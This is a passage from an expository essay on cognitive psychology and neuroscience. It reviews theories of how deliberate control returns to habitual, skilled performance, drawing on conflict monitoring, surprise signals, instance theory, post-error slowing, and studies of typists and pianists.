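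Conflict effects also have a different explanation in this model. Until an outcome arrives, every expectation is unmet, so the signal is roughly the sum of all current expectations. A mismatched flanker display adds an expectation of the wrong response to an already strong expectation of the right one, which raises the sum. The sum would rise even if the two responses were compatible. In Alexander and Brown's view, the ACC may respond to the number of things a person is predicting, and conflict is one way to increase that number.

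It's less clear how surprise restores deliberate control. In the simulation, surprise changes how fast the model learns. A large, isolated surprise in a stable setting slows learning. The rationale is that a rare event is probably noise, so it shouldn't overturn a good habit. Separately, the model's predictions can inhibit a response that is likely to end badly. Alexander and Brown suggest that negative surprise could also make other brain regions change strategy, but they didn't simulate that.

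Responses to complete novelty are also hard to explain by negative surprise, because a person who expects nothing in particular has no expected event that can fail to occur. The model has a companion signal for unpredicted events, which would cover this case. *A general role for medial prefrontal cortex in event prediction* notes that the medial prefrontal cortex responds to new stimuli and to events that call for no action, and extends the model from the outcomes of actions to events in general. Most real novelty is only partial, so negative surprise can still occur, as when the driver meets an unfamiliar barrier where she expected an open road.

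### Whether control is worth its cost

Conflict, disappointment and surprise can each indicate that more control might help, but people don't always respond by trying harder. *The expected value of control* (Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen, 2013) treats the return of control as a decision with benefits and drawbacks. It cites experiments in which people avoided mentally demanding tasks, sometimes giving up a reward to do so, as evidence that exerting control is itself a drawback.

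A control signal, in their theory, has an identity and an intensity. Its identity is what it is meant to change, such as attention to the ink colour or caution in responding, and its intensity is how strongly it changes it. This distinction addresses the gap in the conflict model, where a level of conflict couldn't indicate which adjustment to make. The expected value of a control signal is

EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

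The state is the current situation, including the person's motivation. To evaluate a signal, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability under that signal, adds up the results and subtracts the signal's cost, which rises with its intensity. An outcome's value includes its immediate reward and a discounted share of the best the person could do from there. So an effort that brings no immediate reward can still be worthwhile if it leads to a better position.

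Suppose someone is paid for each ink colour she names correctly and gets nothing for a mistake. She can use no extra control, a moderate amount or a great deal. Her chance of being correct is then 60, 90 or 95 per cent respectively, and the penalty for using that much control is 0, 1 or 3. All the numbers are invented, and the table leaves out future rewards.

| Extra control | Pay of 2 | Pay of 10 | Pay of 50 |
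|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.2 | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| Moderate | 0.8 | 8.0 | 44.0 |
| Strong | −1.1 | 6.5 | 44.5 |

If the pay is 2, her best choice is to make no extra effort and accept the mistakes. At 10, moderate control is best, and at 50, strong control is best by a small margin. The conflict between word and colour could be the same in all three cases. If the task were so hard that control made no difference to her chances, she would do best to make no extra effort, however much conflict there was.

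In Shenhav and colleagues' account, the ACC handles monitoring and selects the control signal, which the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, carries out. Conflict still provides information about how much control a task needs, and this information can arrive earlier than feedback and may be more sensitive. Response delays, errors and pain also provide this kind of information, while an unexpected cue may indicate that the person should be doing a different task.

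The formula still depends on a separate process to detect change, because a person keeps using a chosen control signal until monitoring shows that the state has changed. Applying the theory also requires probabilities and values that a person in an unfamiliar situation may not have. It describes what a well-designed controller would maximise, and it can explain why control fails to return when the stakes are low. It is less useful for explaining how a driver with one second to react could compare all her options.

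### When no stored strategy fits

More effort doesn't help if the person is using the wrong strategy. Collins and Koechlin (2012), in *Reasoning, learning, and creativity*, modelled how someone might find out that none of her usual strategies applies. They propose that the frontal lobes keep track of at most three or four strategies at once and estimate how reliably each predicts the results of actions. As long as one seems more reliable than not, it guides behaviour. When none does, the person puts together a new strategy, partly from older ones in long-term memory, and tries it out.

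In a card-sorting game, a player knows how to sort by colour, by shape and by number, and she estimates the probability that each rule is reliable. If the examiner switches from colour to shape without telling her, her estimate for shape will soon pass one half and she will switch too. If the examiner instead switches to a rule she has never used, her estimates might settle at 0.30 for colour, 0.25 for shape and 0.20 for number. Picking the highest would mean sorting by colour and failing most of the time. But because she tests whether any rule is more likely to be reliable than not, and none is, she has grounds to look for a new one.

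This is the most direct answer so far to the problem of novelty, because the signal is that all the tracked strategies look unreliable. But it depends on having outcomes to judge by. The player has to sort some cards wrongly before her estimates fall, and a driver can't hit several barriers to find out that her route is unreliable. Because monitoring is limited, the player may also know the right strategy without currently tracking it. All the tracked ones will then look unreliable, and she will start building a "new" strategy that may turn out to be an old one retrieved from memory.

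A faster signal may come from noradrenaline (norepinephrine), which the locus coeruleus, a small structure in the brainstem, releases throughout much of the brain. *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts* (Dayan and Yu, 2005) proposes that a short burst of noradrenaline signals an unexpected change of state within a task and acts as an interrupt. Dayan and Yu had earlier linked noradrenaline to uncertainty that builds up over minutes or longer as the rules of a situation change, but that idea didn't explain the short bursts that occur when familiar stimuli appear in well-learned tasks.

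The term "interrupt" comes from computing, where it means a signal that makes a computer suspend what it is doing and deal with an event such as a key press or a timer running out. Higher-level programs set in advance which events can interrupt, so the computer doesn't have to keep checking for them. By analogy, a person can carry out a routine without constantly supervising it, provided that their expectations determine which events are unusual enough to stop it.

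A simple calculation shows how quickly this could work. Suppose the driver puts the chance of a closure at 1 per cent, then glimpses an orange sign that is 90 times as likely on a closed road as on an open one. The chance of a closure rises to 0.01 × 90 divided by (0.01 × 90 + 0.99), or about 48 per cent. A closure is still slightly less likely than not, but the possibility has gone from negligible to urgent before she has made any mistake.

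*Phasic norepinephrine is a neural interrupt signal for unexpected events* (2019) describes an interrupt triggered by events that deviate so much from a model's predictions that the model must have failed. In this account, the interrupt starts the process of updating the model. MIT News reports a mouse study that fits the general idea. The locus coeruleus encoded unexpected events, and noradrenaline helped the animals' brains learn from surprising outcomes. However, learning from a surprise is not the same as resuming deliberate control. An interrupt by itself only stops the routine or draws attention away from it, so something like Collins and Koechlin's process would still have to find out what to do next.

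### What each signal would catch

The signals differ in which of the driver's three problems they would detect, and when.

| Signal | Novelty | Response conflict | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Only if several responses become active | Yes, often before the response | Only if the correct response becomes active too |
| Worse-than-expected outcome | Only once prospects visibly worsen | Not by itself | Yes, once the person can recognise it |
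| Predicted outcome that fails to occur | If the person had a definite expectation | Indirectly, through extra predictions | Yes, unless errors are expected |
| No reliable strategy | Yes, after enough failed predictions | Not by itself | After repeated errors |
| Interrupt | Yes, if the event is unlikely enough | Not by itself | If the error is unexpected |

Conflict can signal a need for control before anything has gone wrong, but it depends on the right response being active. In the Stroop model, conflict is a useful sign of insufficient control because it rises as control weakens, but only up to a point. Suppose conflict is measured as the product of the activations for the colour and the word. With strong control, these might be 0.9 for the colour and 0.1 for the word, giving 0.09. With weaker control, they might be 0.5 each, giving 0.25. If control lapses so far that the word reaches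 0.95 and the colour only 0.05, the product falls to about 0.05, so a person who has entirely forgotten to name the colour has less measured conflict than one who is naming it well.

The driver who misses the turning to the pharmacy is in this position, since nothing seriously competes with her habit at the junction. The familiar street appears where she expects it, so she isn't surprised. The drive is going as well as usual, and her route is a reliable way to get home. All five signals depend on comparing her performance with something currently active in her mind, either a competing response or an expectation, and everything active is consistent with the habit.

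She may discover the mistake only when she gets home and sees the empty medicine packet, which reactivates the intention. Reason's man in the gardening boots had a better chance of noticing his mistake early. If he still expected to drive to work when he reached the garage, the boots would have contradicted that expectation.

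## Slower processing can return without a supervisor or a monitor

Control may sometimes return without a conflict monitor or an interrupt detecting trouble. If a slow process starts on every trial but usually finishes too late to matter, it will supply the answer whenever the fast process has none. Logan (1988) developed this idea in detail in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*.

### A race between calculation and memory

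Logan assumes that a beginner starts with a general algorithm, a procedure that is slow but good enough for the task. For example, a child might add 4 and 3 by counting. Each time she attends to a problem, she also stores a separate memory, or "instance", of her goal, the problem, how she interpreted it and her response. When she meets the same problem again, she starts to retrieve these memories whether or not she wants to. The algorithm and the memories race, and whichever finishes first controls the response. Logan calls the performance automatic when the response comes from memory.

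In this account, practice adds memories without speeding up the algorithm or the retrieval of any single memory. The more memories there are, the more likely it is that at least one comes back quickly. As an invented example, suppose that retrieving a single memory takes 2,000 milliseconds on average and that retrieval times follow an exponential distribution. The chance that a memory has not been retrieved after t milliseconds is e^(−t/2000). If retrieval times are independent, the chance that none of n memories has been retrieved is that quantity raised to the nth power, or e^(−nt/2000). The fastest retrieval time therefore also follows an exponential distribution, with an average of 2,000/n milliseconds, which is 100 milliseconds for 20 memories.

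If the algorithm's times also vary exponentially, with an average of 1,000 milliseconds, it is twice as fast on average as a single memory. Its chance of finishing before all n memories is then 2/(2 + n).

| Memories of the item | Average fastest retrieval (ms) | Algorithm wins | Average winning time (ms) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 67% | 667 |
| 5 | 400 | 29% | 286 |
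| 20 | 100 | 9% | 91 |
| 100 | 20 | 2% | 20 |

The times exclude seeing the item and pressing a key. The first row describes an unfamiliar item. There are no memories of it to retrieve, so the algorithm supplies the answer. Someone who has been answering in 91 milliseconds suddenly takes 1,000 and seems to have gone back to working out the answer, although nothing detected the novelty or triggered a change.

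The gains in the table are large at first and then shrink, as in real skills from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems. Real practice curves are usually less steep than the one in the table. Logan matches them more closely by using a more flexible distribution, or by assuming that people fail to store or retrieve some episodes. The theory also predicts that the spread of response times shrinks along a curve with the same exponent as the average. According to Logan, no other theory of skill predicted this, and the prediction held up well in his experiments.

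Logan's account might still need a supervisor in one case. Logan allows that people may eventually decide to trust memory and stop running the algorithm. If they do, the algorithm won't be running when an unfamiliar item appears, and something will have to restart it. A time limit on retrieval might be enough, but this would still require detecting that no answer had come. Logan's simulations avoid the problem by running the algorithm on every trial.

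### Tests with new items

If practice adds memories of particular items, it should help little with new ones. In Logan's first experiment, people judged whether strings of four letters were English words. One condition presented the same 10 words and 10 nonwords 16 times each, while the other used new strings in every block. Responses to the repeated strings became much faster, but responses to new strings improved only slightly, so most of the gain came from repeating those particular strings rather than from general practice at the task.

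In the next two experiments, Logan mixed new and repeated strings at random, and people were still faster on the repeated ones. They didn't know when a new string was coming, so they couldn't have become more careful in advance, and any return to slower processing had to happen within the trial. The race produces this return without a signal, but a very fast novelty signal could also produce it, and response times alone can't distinguish the two.

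A fourth experiment shows more directly that people fell back on counting. Participants judged equations such as A + 2 = C, which is true because C is two letters after A. Beginners typically count through the alphabet, taking about 400 to 500 milliseconds per step, so the extra time needed to add a larger number indicates whether they are counting. Participants practised with ten letters from one half of the alphabet, seeing each of 80 equations 72 times over 12 sessions. By the end, adding 5 took hardly longer than adding 2. When they then had a session with letters from the other half, they responded much more slowly, and each step again added about 400 milliseconds.

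This is good evidence that participants had gone back to counting, but weaker evidence that they did so without a monitor prompting them, because a whole session of unfamiliar letters is hard to miss. Several participants also said that during training they had set out to memorise the "+ 5" equations because these were the hardest, and progress on them sped up abruptly after about 24 presentations. When Logan tried the task, he remembered E + 5 = J by thinking of the psychologist E. J. Gibson. A race between counting and memory can explain why such memories win once they exist, but it doesn't explain why someone decides to create them.

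The equations were also either old or new, with nothing in between. In Logan's version of the theory, memories of one item have no effect on another, however similar, and he accepts that this would have to change. According to *Motor control for instance*, researchers have since extended instance theory to reading, typing and even basic movements such as reaching and walking. Similarity is hard to ignore in movement, since no two reaches are identical. It also matters for novelty, because a familiar junction with an unfamiliar barrier across it may resemble the old junction closely enough to bring back the old response.

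### When a familiar item needs a different answer

Suppose someone has 20 memories of an item and the rule changes, so that the old answer is now wrong. With the numbers above, an old memory still wins 20 races out of 22, and the person is wrong about 91 per cent of the time. Even if she stores the correct answer after every trial, she needs 18 more trials before the old answer wins only half the time. So although she is slow and usually right on an unfamiliar item, she is fast and usually wrong when a familiar item has a new answer, which is when deliberate control would be most useful.

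Logan offers two solutions, both originally meant for tasks in which people keep giving different answers to the same item. In the first, the person ignores the memories because they disagree, and relies on the algorithm instead. This can't work just after a change, when all the memories still agree on the old answer. Later, something has to detect the disagreement, and it would do much the same job as a conflict monitor.

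His other suggestion is more promising. The current instruction may be part of the retrieval cue, so that an item mainly brings back what the person did with it under the same instruction. When the instruction changes, few memories match, and the algorithm again finishes before retrieval does. Logan cites experiments from 1983 in which Henik, Friedrich and Kellogg eliminated Stroop interference by having people search the word for a letter, which suggests that what people retrieve when they see a word depends on what they are trying to do with it.

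Logan's fifth experiment fits either suggestion. Some participants alternated between judging whether a string was a word and judging whether they could pronounce it, while others always answered the same question. Those who alternated, starting with word judgements, benefited less from repetition than those who made only word judgements. Yet they could estimate how often they had seen each string at least as well, so they had the memories but made less use of them. The results for people who began with pronunciation were less clear.

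A new instruction doesn't fully stop old learning from affecting performance. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants knew that targets and distractors had swapped roles, yet they did worse than before any practice. If the instruction had blocked the old memories, they should have done about as well as beginners. Logan replies that visual search also trains attention to jump to the targets, a separate kind of learning that tasks such as alphabet arithmetic don't involve. That may well be right about the letter searches, but the ordinary Stroop task involves no search through a display, and reading still interferes when people know they should name the ink color.

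Logan still allows for control. He writes that people can "choose" between a retrieved answer and the algorithm, depending on whether the answer suits their current goal, and he offers the race as the simplest way to model that choice. People can also hold back a retrieved answer before acting on it, though its speed leaves them less time to do so. In the race model, nothing needs to trigger slower processing when an item is new, but the model doesn't explain what rejects a wrong answer that people retrieve quickly and confidently.

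### Control as something people learn

Rejecting a habit may itself become a habit. In *Grounding cognitive control in associative learning*, Braem, Abrahamse and colleagues propose that control emerges from networks of associations among perceptions, movements and goals. A driver who has often met roadworks after an orange sign could learn to slow down and look for another route when she sees one, much as she drives off when a light turns green. The sign would directly activate careful driving, so no supervisor would have to compare her routine with her goal.

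Braem and colleagues review research on conflict, task switching, stopping and attention. In all four areas, control depends on context, can operate without awareness and varies with reward. They argue that these are also features of ordinary learning, and that control could therefore regulate itself without a collection of homunculi. *Getting a grip on cognitive flexibility* gives some support for this view, reporting that simple incentives can condition people to be more flexible and that contextual cues can trigger this flexibility even when people don't consciously see them.

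The same may be true of stopping a response. In *The inhibitory control reflex*, Verbruggen, Best and colleagues (2014) review evidence that stopping can become a "learned reflex" that a stimulus triggers once people associate it with stopping. They don't conclude that all stopping works this way, and their model combines learned associations with executive control.

Some apparent control may have an even simpler explanation. Suppose the word "red" appears in blue ink on eight trials out of ten. A person can learn that "red" usually calls for the answer "blue" and respond quickly without concentrating any harder on the ink. *Is Conflict Adaptation an Illusion?* (Schmidt, Notebaert and Van Den Bussche, 2015) introduces a collection of papers on whether there is still evidence that control adapts to conflict after researchers account for simpler mechanisms.

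In *A Rational Analysis of Cognitive Control in a Speeded Discrimination Task*, Mozer, Colagrosso and Huber model an experiment in which people pressed one key for the letter X and another for any other letter. When one of these responses was correct on only 17 per cent of trials, people were slower and less accurate on those trials. An earlier model explained this with a conflict monitor that made people more cautious. In the newer model, the rare response starts with a low expected probability, learned from its frequency, so the evidence for it takes longer to prevail. With only two fitted parameters, the model closely matched people's speed and accuracy, including the effects of the last few trials. The model still includes some control, because it chooses when to respond by weighing the expected chance of an error against the time lost by waiting.

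Bugg (2014) tested when people stop relying on associations. Her experiments all varied the overall amount of conflict in the same way, but people could predict most of the correct responses from simple associations in only some of them. Young adults showed signs of conflict-triggered control only in the experiments where they couldn't do this, so conflict alone was not enough to bring control back. Bugg calls top-down control a "last resort", which people use when relying on associations doesn't serve the task. This is similar to Logan's race, in which slower processing matters only when the fast route fails. But her results also count against explaining everything by association, since young adults did turn to something else when associations failed. Older adults did not do so in a condition where young adults did.

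Learned control also depends on past experience, so a truly new situation may not activate any useful setting. Yet people can follow some new rules as soon as they hear them. If an experimenter says "from now on, press the left key for X", most people will try to do it on the next trial, without any practice. Braem and colleagues include goals in their networks, and an instruction can act on those goals. It is harder to explain how a goal held for a few seconds can compete with a habit of many years.

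### Slowing as an interruption

People often respond more slowly after a mistake, and the usual explanation is that they are being more careful. Notebaert, Houtman and colleagues (2009), in *Post-error slowing*, suggest that much of this slowing may come from an orienting response rather than from control. Mistakes are usually rare, and rare events trigger this response, which turns attention toward the event and away from the task. Returning to the task takes time, which delays the next response.

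This account predicts that people should also slow down after a correct response if they are usually wrong, and after a rare sound unrelated to the task. Notebaert and colleagues found both effects, and greater caution after mistakes wouldn't explain either one.

The orienting account can also explain a puzzling finding about people with frontal-lobe damage. In a 2000 study by Gehring and Knight, these patients corrected fewer of their errors than healthy people did but slowed down normally afterwards. Cohen, Botvinick and Carter took this to mean that there are several control mechanisms, one of which bypasses the frontal cortex. If the slowing is only an interruption, as the orienting account holds, it doesn't require the extra mechanism.

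Other studies suggest that errors do more than interrupt people. *Testing theories of post-error slowing* analysed a very large set of word judgements with the drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence to a threshold. In this model, caution raises the threshold, while distraction adds time without changing the amount of evidence needed. Slowing after errors mainly reflected a higher threshold, with no sign of distraction. In *Rapid adaptive adjustments of selective attention following error*, Steinhauser and Andersen (2019) tracked attention through the brain's electrical responses to stimuli that stayed in view. Errors immediately shifted attention toward the stimuli that mattered for the task, the opposite of what one would expect if errors simply distracted people.

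Orienting could still come first and help start the adjustment. Murphy, van Moort and Nieuwenhuis (2016), in *The Pupillary Orienting Response Predicts Adaptive Behavioral Adjustment after Errors*, measured pupil widening, a standard sign of orienting, after people made mistakes. They left long gaps between trials so that the response could fade before the next one. The more the pupils widened, the more people slowed down and the more likely they were to get the next trial right.

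Wessel (2018), in *An adaptive orienting theory of error processing*, proposes that any unexpected outcome of an action first interrupts behaviour and thought and directs attention to its source. If the outcome was an error, controlled processing then adjusts how the person does the task. *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents* extends this sequence to other people's mistakes. Participants slowed down after seeing a partner make one, even when it had no effect on their own goal.

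The first stage follows surprise of any kind, which fits the idea that slowing needs no supervisor. The second stage follows only errors, so it requires something more than surprise to distinguish an error from a merely unexpected result.

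## Control never left the skilled performer

Some philosophers and psychologists reject the assumption, shared by the accounts so far, that practice removes deliberate control from a skill and trouble brings it back. They think experts keep controlling what they do while automatic processes handle the details, and that an apparent return of control is only a change in its target. A driver on a clear motorway may leave the steering to habit while she thinks about which lane to use. On ice, she starts thinking about the steering, and her control moves to a finer level of the action.

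### Whether experts think while they act

Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016), in *Cognition in Skilled Action*, propose that cognitive processes contribute to almost all skilled action. Their theory, now called Mesh, divides the work roughly by level. Deliberate control handles strategy and fits the action to the circumstances, while automatic processes produce the movements. Deliberate control also contributes more as the task gets harder. Supporters apply this even to golf putting, which looks purely physical. A golfer may have an automatic stroke and still have to judge the slope and decide how hard to hit the ball.

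A second task often does little harm to expert performance, and Mesh theory has to explain why. Its explanation is that experts need little control when conditions are easy, so they have attention to spare. This makes the theory harder to test, because any lack of interference could mean that the conditions were too easy.

*Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning* (2022) concludes from a field study of mountain biking that relatively inexperienced riders can solve fairly complex problems while riding. The learner in the study had to cope with major changes in technique and equipment. The paper argues that the adjustments were too large for automatic mechanisms, and too fast and complex for cognition as psychologists usually understand it, so a mesh of the two explains them better. This suggests that deliberate problem solving can be quick enough to guide a movement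 already under way. But under every theory of skill, learners think about what they are doing, so the study provides little evidence about whether experts still do.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart defended the opposite view in 1986, that deliberate control leaves skilled performers and returns when their performance breaks down. They argued that an expert sees what the situation calls for and responds, without consulting rules or working out what to do. Experts may reflect to improve, but deliberation has no role while performance is going well.

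Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, argues that experts often think about their actions while performing, and that this need not harm their performance. One of her reasons is that many experts keep improving, and someone who only repeated a settled habit could not notice a weakness and work on it. This is a good argument that experts think during training, but it is less decisive about performance, because a dancer could analyse her mistakes in the studio and stop thinking about them on stage.

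In *Perils of Automaticity*, Toner, Montero and Moran set out the usual case for automatic expertise, that it lets performers attend to strategy instead of mechanics. This is surprisingly close to Mesh, which also has the expert thinking about strategy while the movements are largely automatic. The two views differ on whether this thinking shapes the movements as they happen or merely selects a routine that then runs on its own. The Dreyfus brothers would deny that an expert needs even to think about strategy when all is going well.

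Both sides rely heavily on performers' reports of how skilled action feels, which are hard to weigh as evidence. A pianist may have deliberated briefly and forgotten it, or may remember thinking hard about a phrase when those thoughts had no effect on the playing.

The driver who misses the turning to the pharmacy is a problem for the claim that control always stays at the higher level. She steers well but takes the wrong route, so she fails at strategy, the level where control was supposed to remain. Montero can reply that her claim is about serious experts trying to excel, not people commuting. Christensen and Sutton see more continuity between everyday and elite skill, so they can't dismiss the case as easily. They could say that the driver's control was still active but had moved to a different problem, such as her work. But that would mean control had left the driving, as the other theories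 describe.

### Two loops in skilled typing

Typing lets researchers test the division into levels without relying only on how the skill feels. The screen normally shows whatever a typist's fingers have typed, so it's hard to know whether she detects a mistake from the screen or from her fingers. Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump separated the two in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010). As skilled typists copied words, software secretly inserted errors on the screen into some words they had typed correctly and fixed some of their real errors. Logan and Crump then compared the typists' reports of their own errors with their typing speed.

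| Keystrokes | Word on the screen | Typist's report | Typing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct | Normal speed |
| Correct | Error inserted by the software | Error | Normal speed |
| Wrong | Wrong | Error | Slower |
| Wrong | Corrected by the software | Correct | Slower |

In their reports, the typists tended to accept blame for errors that the software had inserted and take credit for words that it had corrected. But their typing slowed after their own errors, even when the screen showed the right word, and did not slow after inserted ones.

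Logan and Crump inferred that two processes detect errors, one that checks the screen and one that checks the keystrokes. Typists reported inserted errors without slowing down, and they slowed after corrected errors without reporting them. A single process could explain either result but not both. If reporting an error took less evidence than slowing, typists could report errors without slowing, but they should also have reported any error that slowed them. If slowing took less evidence, they should have slowed after the inserted errors they reported.

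They place these processes in two nested loops. The outer loop starts from what the typist wants to write or copy, passes one word at a time to the inner loop and checks the result on the screen. The inner loop turns each word into letters and keystrokes and checks these by the feel of the movements. On this account, the outer loop can work without information about which finger types which letter. An earlier article, *The Left Hand Doesn't Know What the Right Hand Is Doing*, supports this by showing that typists slow down and make more errors when they have to attend to their hands.

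The results also bear on the proposal that slowing after a mistake is mostly a reaction to surprise. A typo that the typist didn't make is unexpected, but it didn't slow her fingers. Perhaps she noticed it too late, or the inner loop doesn't respond to what she sees. Either way, surprise at the outcome on the screen can't explain why she slowed after a real error that the software had already removed.

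The reports are less conclusive about what the typists were aware of. A typist might faintly sense that she has hit the wrong key, then see the right word on the screen and decide she was mistaken. She would report the word as correct even though she had partly noticed the slip. The experiments show that a typist can check the screen while the inner loop runs. Because they required typists to judge their work, they don't show that she deliberately checks every word when nobody asks.

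### Error signals before a wrong note

Studies of pianists provide evidence about how early an inner process can detect an error. In *Nobody Is Perfect*, Maidhof, Rieger and colleagues (2009) recorded EEG from ten conservatory students with an average of 15.5 years of formal training. The pianists played scales and scale-like patterns fast, blindfolded and from memory, with both hands playing the same notes an octave apart. The researchers looked for moments when one hand hit a wrong key while the other hit the right one. The scales produced too few of these errors to analyse. In the patterns, each pianist contributed an average of 62 wrong keystrokes and 682 correct ones.

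The voltage at the scalp was more negative before wrong notes than before correct ones, and the difference was greatest about 100 milliseconds before the note sounded. Keypresses were also slower for wrong notes, with an average speed of 59 on a scale from 0 to 127, compared with 64 for correct notes. The average interval before a wrong note was 407 milliseconds, compared with 367 between correct notes. The other hand, which was playing correctly, was delayed by nearly as much but pressed its key at normal speed.

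Maidhof and colleagues explain this with a forward model, a process that predicts the result of a movement before it is complete. When the motor cortex sends a command to the muscles, the brain keeps a copy and uses it to predict which note will follow. It compares the prediction with the intended note, and a mismatch produces an error signal. The signal can occur while the finger is still moving, and may come just early enough to weaken the keypress but too late to prevent it.

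The two-handed design helps rule out some other explanations. If a pianist had remembered the wrong note, both hands should have played it. If the signal came from preparing the finger movement, it should have been stronger on the side of the brain opposite the hand that erred. It wasn't, although only seven pianists made enough errors with each hand for this comparison.

Herrojo Ruiz, Jabusch and Altenmuller (2009), in *Detecting Wrong Notes in Advance*, found a similar signal about 70 milliseconds before wrong notes and traced it to the ACC. The 18 healthy pianists in the study played memorised pieces at a fast tempo, sometimes with the sound off. The early signal didn't depend on hearing the notes, but a later, positive signal was larger when the pianists could hear themselves. According to Maidhof (2013), in *Error monitoring in musicians*, this positive signal appears about 250 milliseconds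 after a wrong note and is probably related to becoming aware of the mistake.

These two signals look like the loops in typing. One process apparently detects a wrong keystroke without using the sound of the note, and a slower one uses the sound. *Making and monitoring errors based on altered auditory feedback* describes a closer musical counterpart of the typing experiment, in which researchers occasionally shifted a note's pitch by a semitone as pianists played. It reports that an error-related negativity came before the pianists' own errors but after the altered notes. The comparison with typing is only an analogy, because the researchers didn't ask the pianists to judge whether each altered note was their own fault.

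How far ahead the brain detects a particular wrong note is less certain than the timings suggest. In the original studies, pianists played more slowly around wrong notes, so the negative signal could have reflected the change in tempo. Maidhof, Pitkäniemi and Tervaniemi (2013), in *Predictive error detection in pianists*, compared right and wrong notes played at similar tempos and still found the signal. But correct notes just before a wrong one produced a very similar signal. Perhaps the brain was registering that the sequence had begun to go wrong but had not yet identified the wrong keystroke.

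They also tracked the pianists' fingers, since a finger touches a key some time before the note sounds. When they timed the brain activity from first touch, wrong notes differed only slightly from correct ones, and the difference came after contact. The signal still precedes the sound, but it may not be pure prediction, because touch may already have given the pianists some evidence of the mistake.

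Detecting an error is also different from correcting it. In *EEG oscillatory patterns are associated with error prediction during music performance*, Herrojo Ruiz, Struebing and colleagues (2010) reanalysed the data from the 18 pianists. Before an error, the electrical rhythms of the medial frontal cortex, which includes the ACC, became more closely synchronised with those over the right lateral prefrontal cortex. According to Maidhof, pianists with stronger synchrony played their wrong notes more softly and slowed down less beforehand. This fits the idea that one region detected the problem and the other adjusted the movement. However, the link is a correlation, and the lateral prefrontal cortex could be taking part in a fast adjustment without deliberation.

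### Musicians and trainee surgeons with different amounts of practice

Jentzsch, Mkrtchian and Kansal (2014), in *Improved effectiveness of performance monitoring in amateur instrumental musicians*, found stronger signs of monitoring in people with more musical practice, the opposite of what we would expect if practice simply shut down control. They divided 36 young adults into four groups by lifetime musical practice, from under 200 hours to over 5,000. All of them did the Stroop task and the Simon task, in which a shape's position on the screen can conflict with the side of the correct key.

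The error negativity was larger in the groups with more practice. These groups also slowed less after errors in the Stroop task, though not in the Simon task, and their accuracy dropped less after errors. The researchers take this to mean that musicians detect mistakes better and recover from them more efficiently. A supporter of continuous control could add that musicians had less control to restore because more of it was already in place.

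However, the participants pressed buttons in unfamiliar laboratory tasks, so the results concern people who play music rather than the control of a practised skill. People who monitor themselves well may also be more likely to keep practising an instrument. With only eight to ten people in each group, a few unusual participants could affect the results considerably.

*Error related negativity in the skilled brain of pianists reveals motor simulation* ties the signal more closely to the skill. Professional pianists and people without musical training watched video clips of hands playing the piano, some with the wrong soundtrack. Mismatched clips produced an error negativity only in the pianists, who had evidently learned which sounds belong to which movements. But they were looking for unrelated targets and were not playing, so this kind of error signal can occur when there is no action to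 control.

The evidence on surgical skill comes from dental students using a drilling simulator. *Frontal theta brain activity varies as a function of surgical experience and task error* (Balkhoyor, Awais and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 first-year students with 20 fourth-year students. It measured frontal theta, a brain rhythm of four to seven cycles per second that researchers often use as a sign of cognitive control. The fourth-year students made fewer errors on average (9.7 per cent compared with 16.5) and had less frontal theta (0.72 compared with 1.23 on the study's scale).

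On its own, this fits the usual view that practice reduces the need for control. But among the experienced students, those with more frontal theta made fewer errors on the harder of two drilling tasks (r = −0.59). The first-year students showed no such relationship. Balkhoyor and colleagues suggest that once someone has the basic skill, extra attention can help when the task becomes demanding. This is close to what Mesh predicts, and would help explain why practice can lower the average amount of control without making control useless.

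The researchers had not predicted that relationship, and it comes from a sample of 20 people. Frontal theta did not differ reliably between the easy and hard tasks, although under Mesh control should increase with difficulty. The hard task may not have been hard enough to show an increase, since errors averaged only 13.9 per cent on it and 12.3 per cent on the easy one. Unlike the recordings from pianists, a measure averaged over a whole task cannot show what happened around each mistake.

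### Whether fast error detection is deliberate control

Fast error detection must count as control for much of this evidence to support the view that control never left the skilled performer. Like deliberate control, the pianists' early signal seems to depend on the performer's goal, because a key is wrong only if the pianist meant to play a different note. The signal may also help to change the movement. But it is fast and comes before the signal associated with awareness. Nobody tested whether the early signal needs attention, for example by giving the pianists a second task.

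If deliberate control is slow and takes up attention, the early signal is better described as automatic monitoring. The pianist findings then show that skilled performers keep monitoring their actions, but not that they keep deliberating. The Dreyfus brothers could accept that, since their idea of skilled coping includes making small corrections without thinking about them. A defender of the supervisory account could accept it too, if error detection is a separate process that runs all the time.

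The philosopher Ellen Fridland objects to drawing the line there. In a passage that *Skilled bodily capacities* (2019) quotes, she argues that a theory of skill can't put all the intelligence into a person's intentions and treat motor control as a brute mechanism. Motor control is itself flexible and gets better at fitting movements to the performer's aims. If any process that flexibly adjusts an action to a goal counts as control, then control never left the pianists, and the early signal is direct evidence of that control.

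However, the wider definition makes the claim much easier to accept. Botvinick's conflict monitor also runs during routine performance, so under this definition his theory also implies that some control is always present. The disagreement over what happens when a slow, attention-demanding process takes over would remain. Wu's definition instead classifies the parts of the pianist's keystroke separately. Her choice of note is controlled because she intended it, while the softening of a wrong note is automatic unless she intended that too.

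Less evidence supports deliberate control in the narrower sense. The outer loop in typing is the best candidate, because it holds the typist's goal and lets her judge the result, but the experiments don't show how much attention she gives it during ordinary typing. The dental students' results suggest that control can still help someone with experience, though the skill may not yet be very automatic for fourth-year students.

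A more direct test would measure strategy and detail separately while something went wrong. Suppose a key begins to stick while a pianist is shaping a long phrase. If her deliberate control merely shifts from the phrasing to her fingers, the phrasing should suffer. If she had been playing without any deliberate control, the phrasing could continue as before while she dealt with the key. A loss of phrasing wouldn't be enough evidence on its own, since attending to her fingers might disturb the whole performance. The researchers would also have to show that a demanding second task spoiled the phrasing before the key stuck.

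## Which signal brings control back

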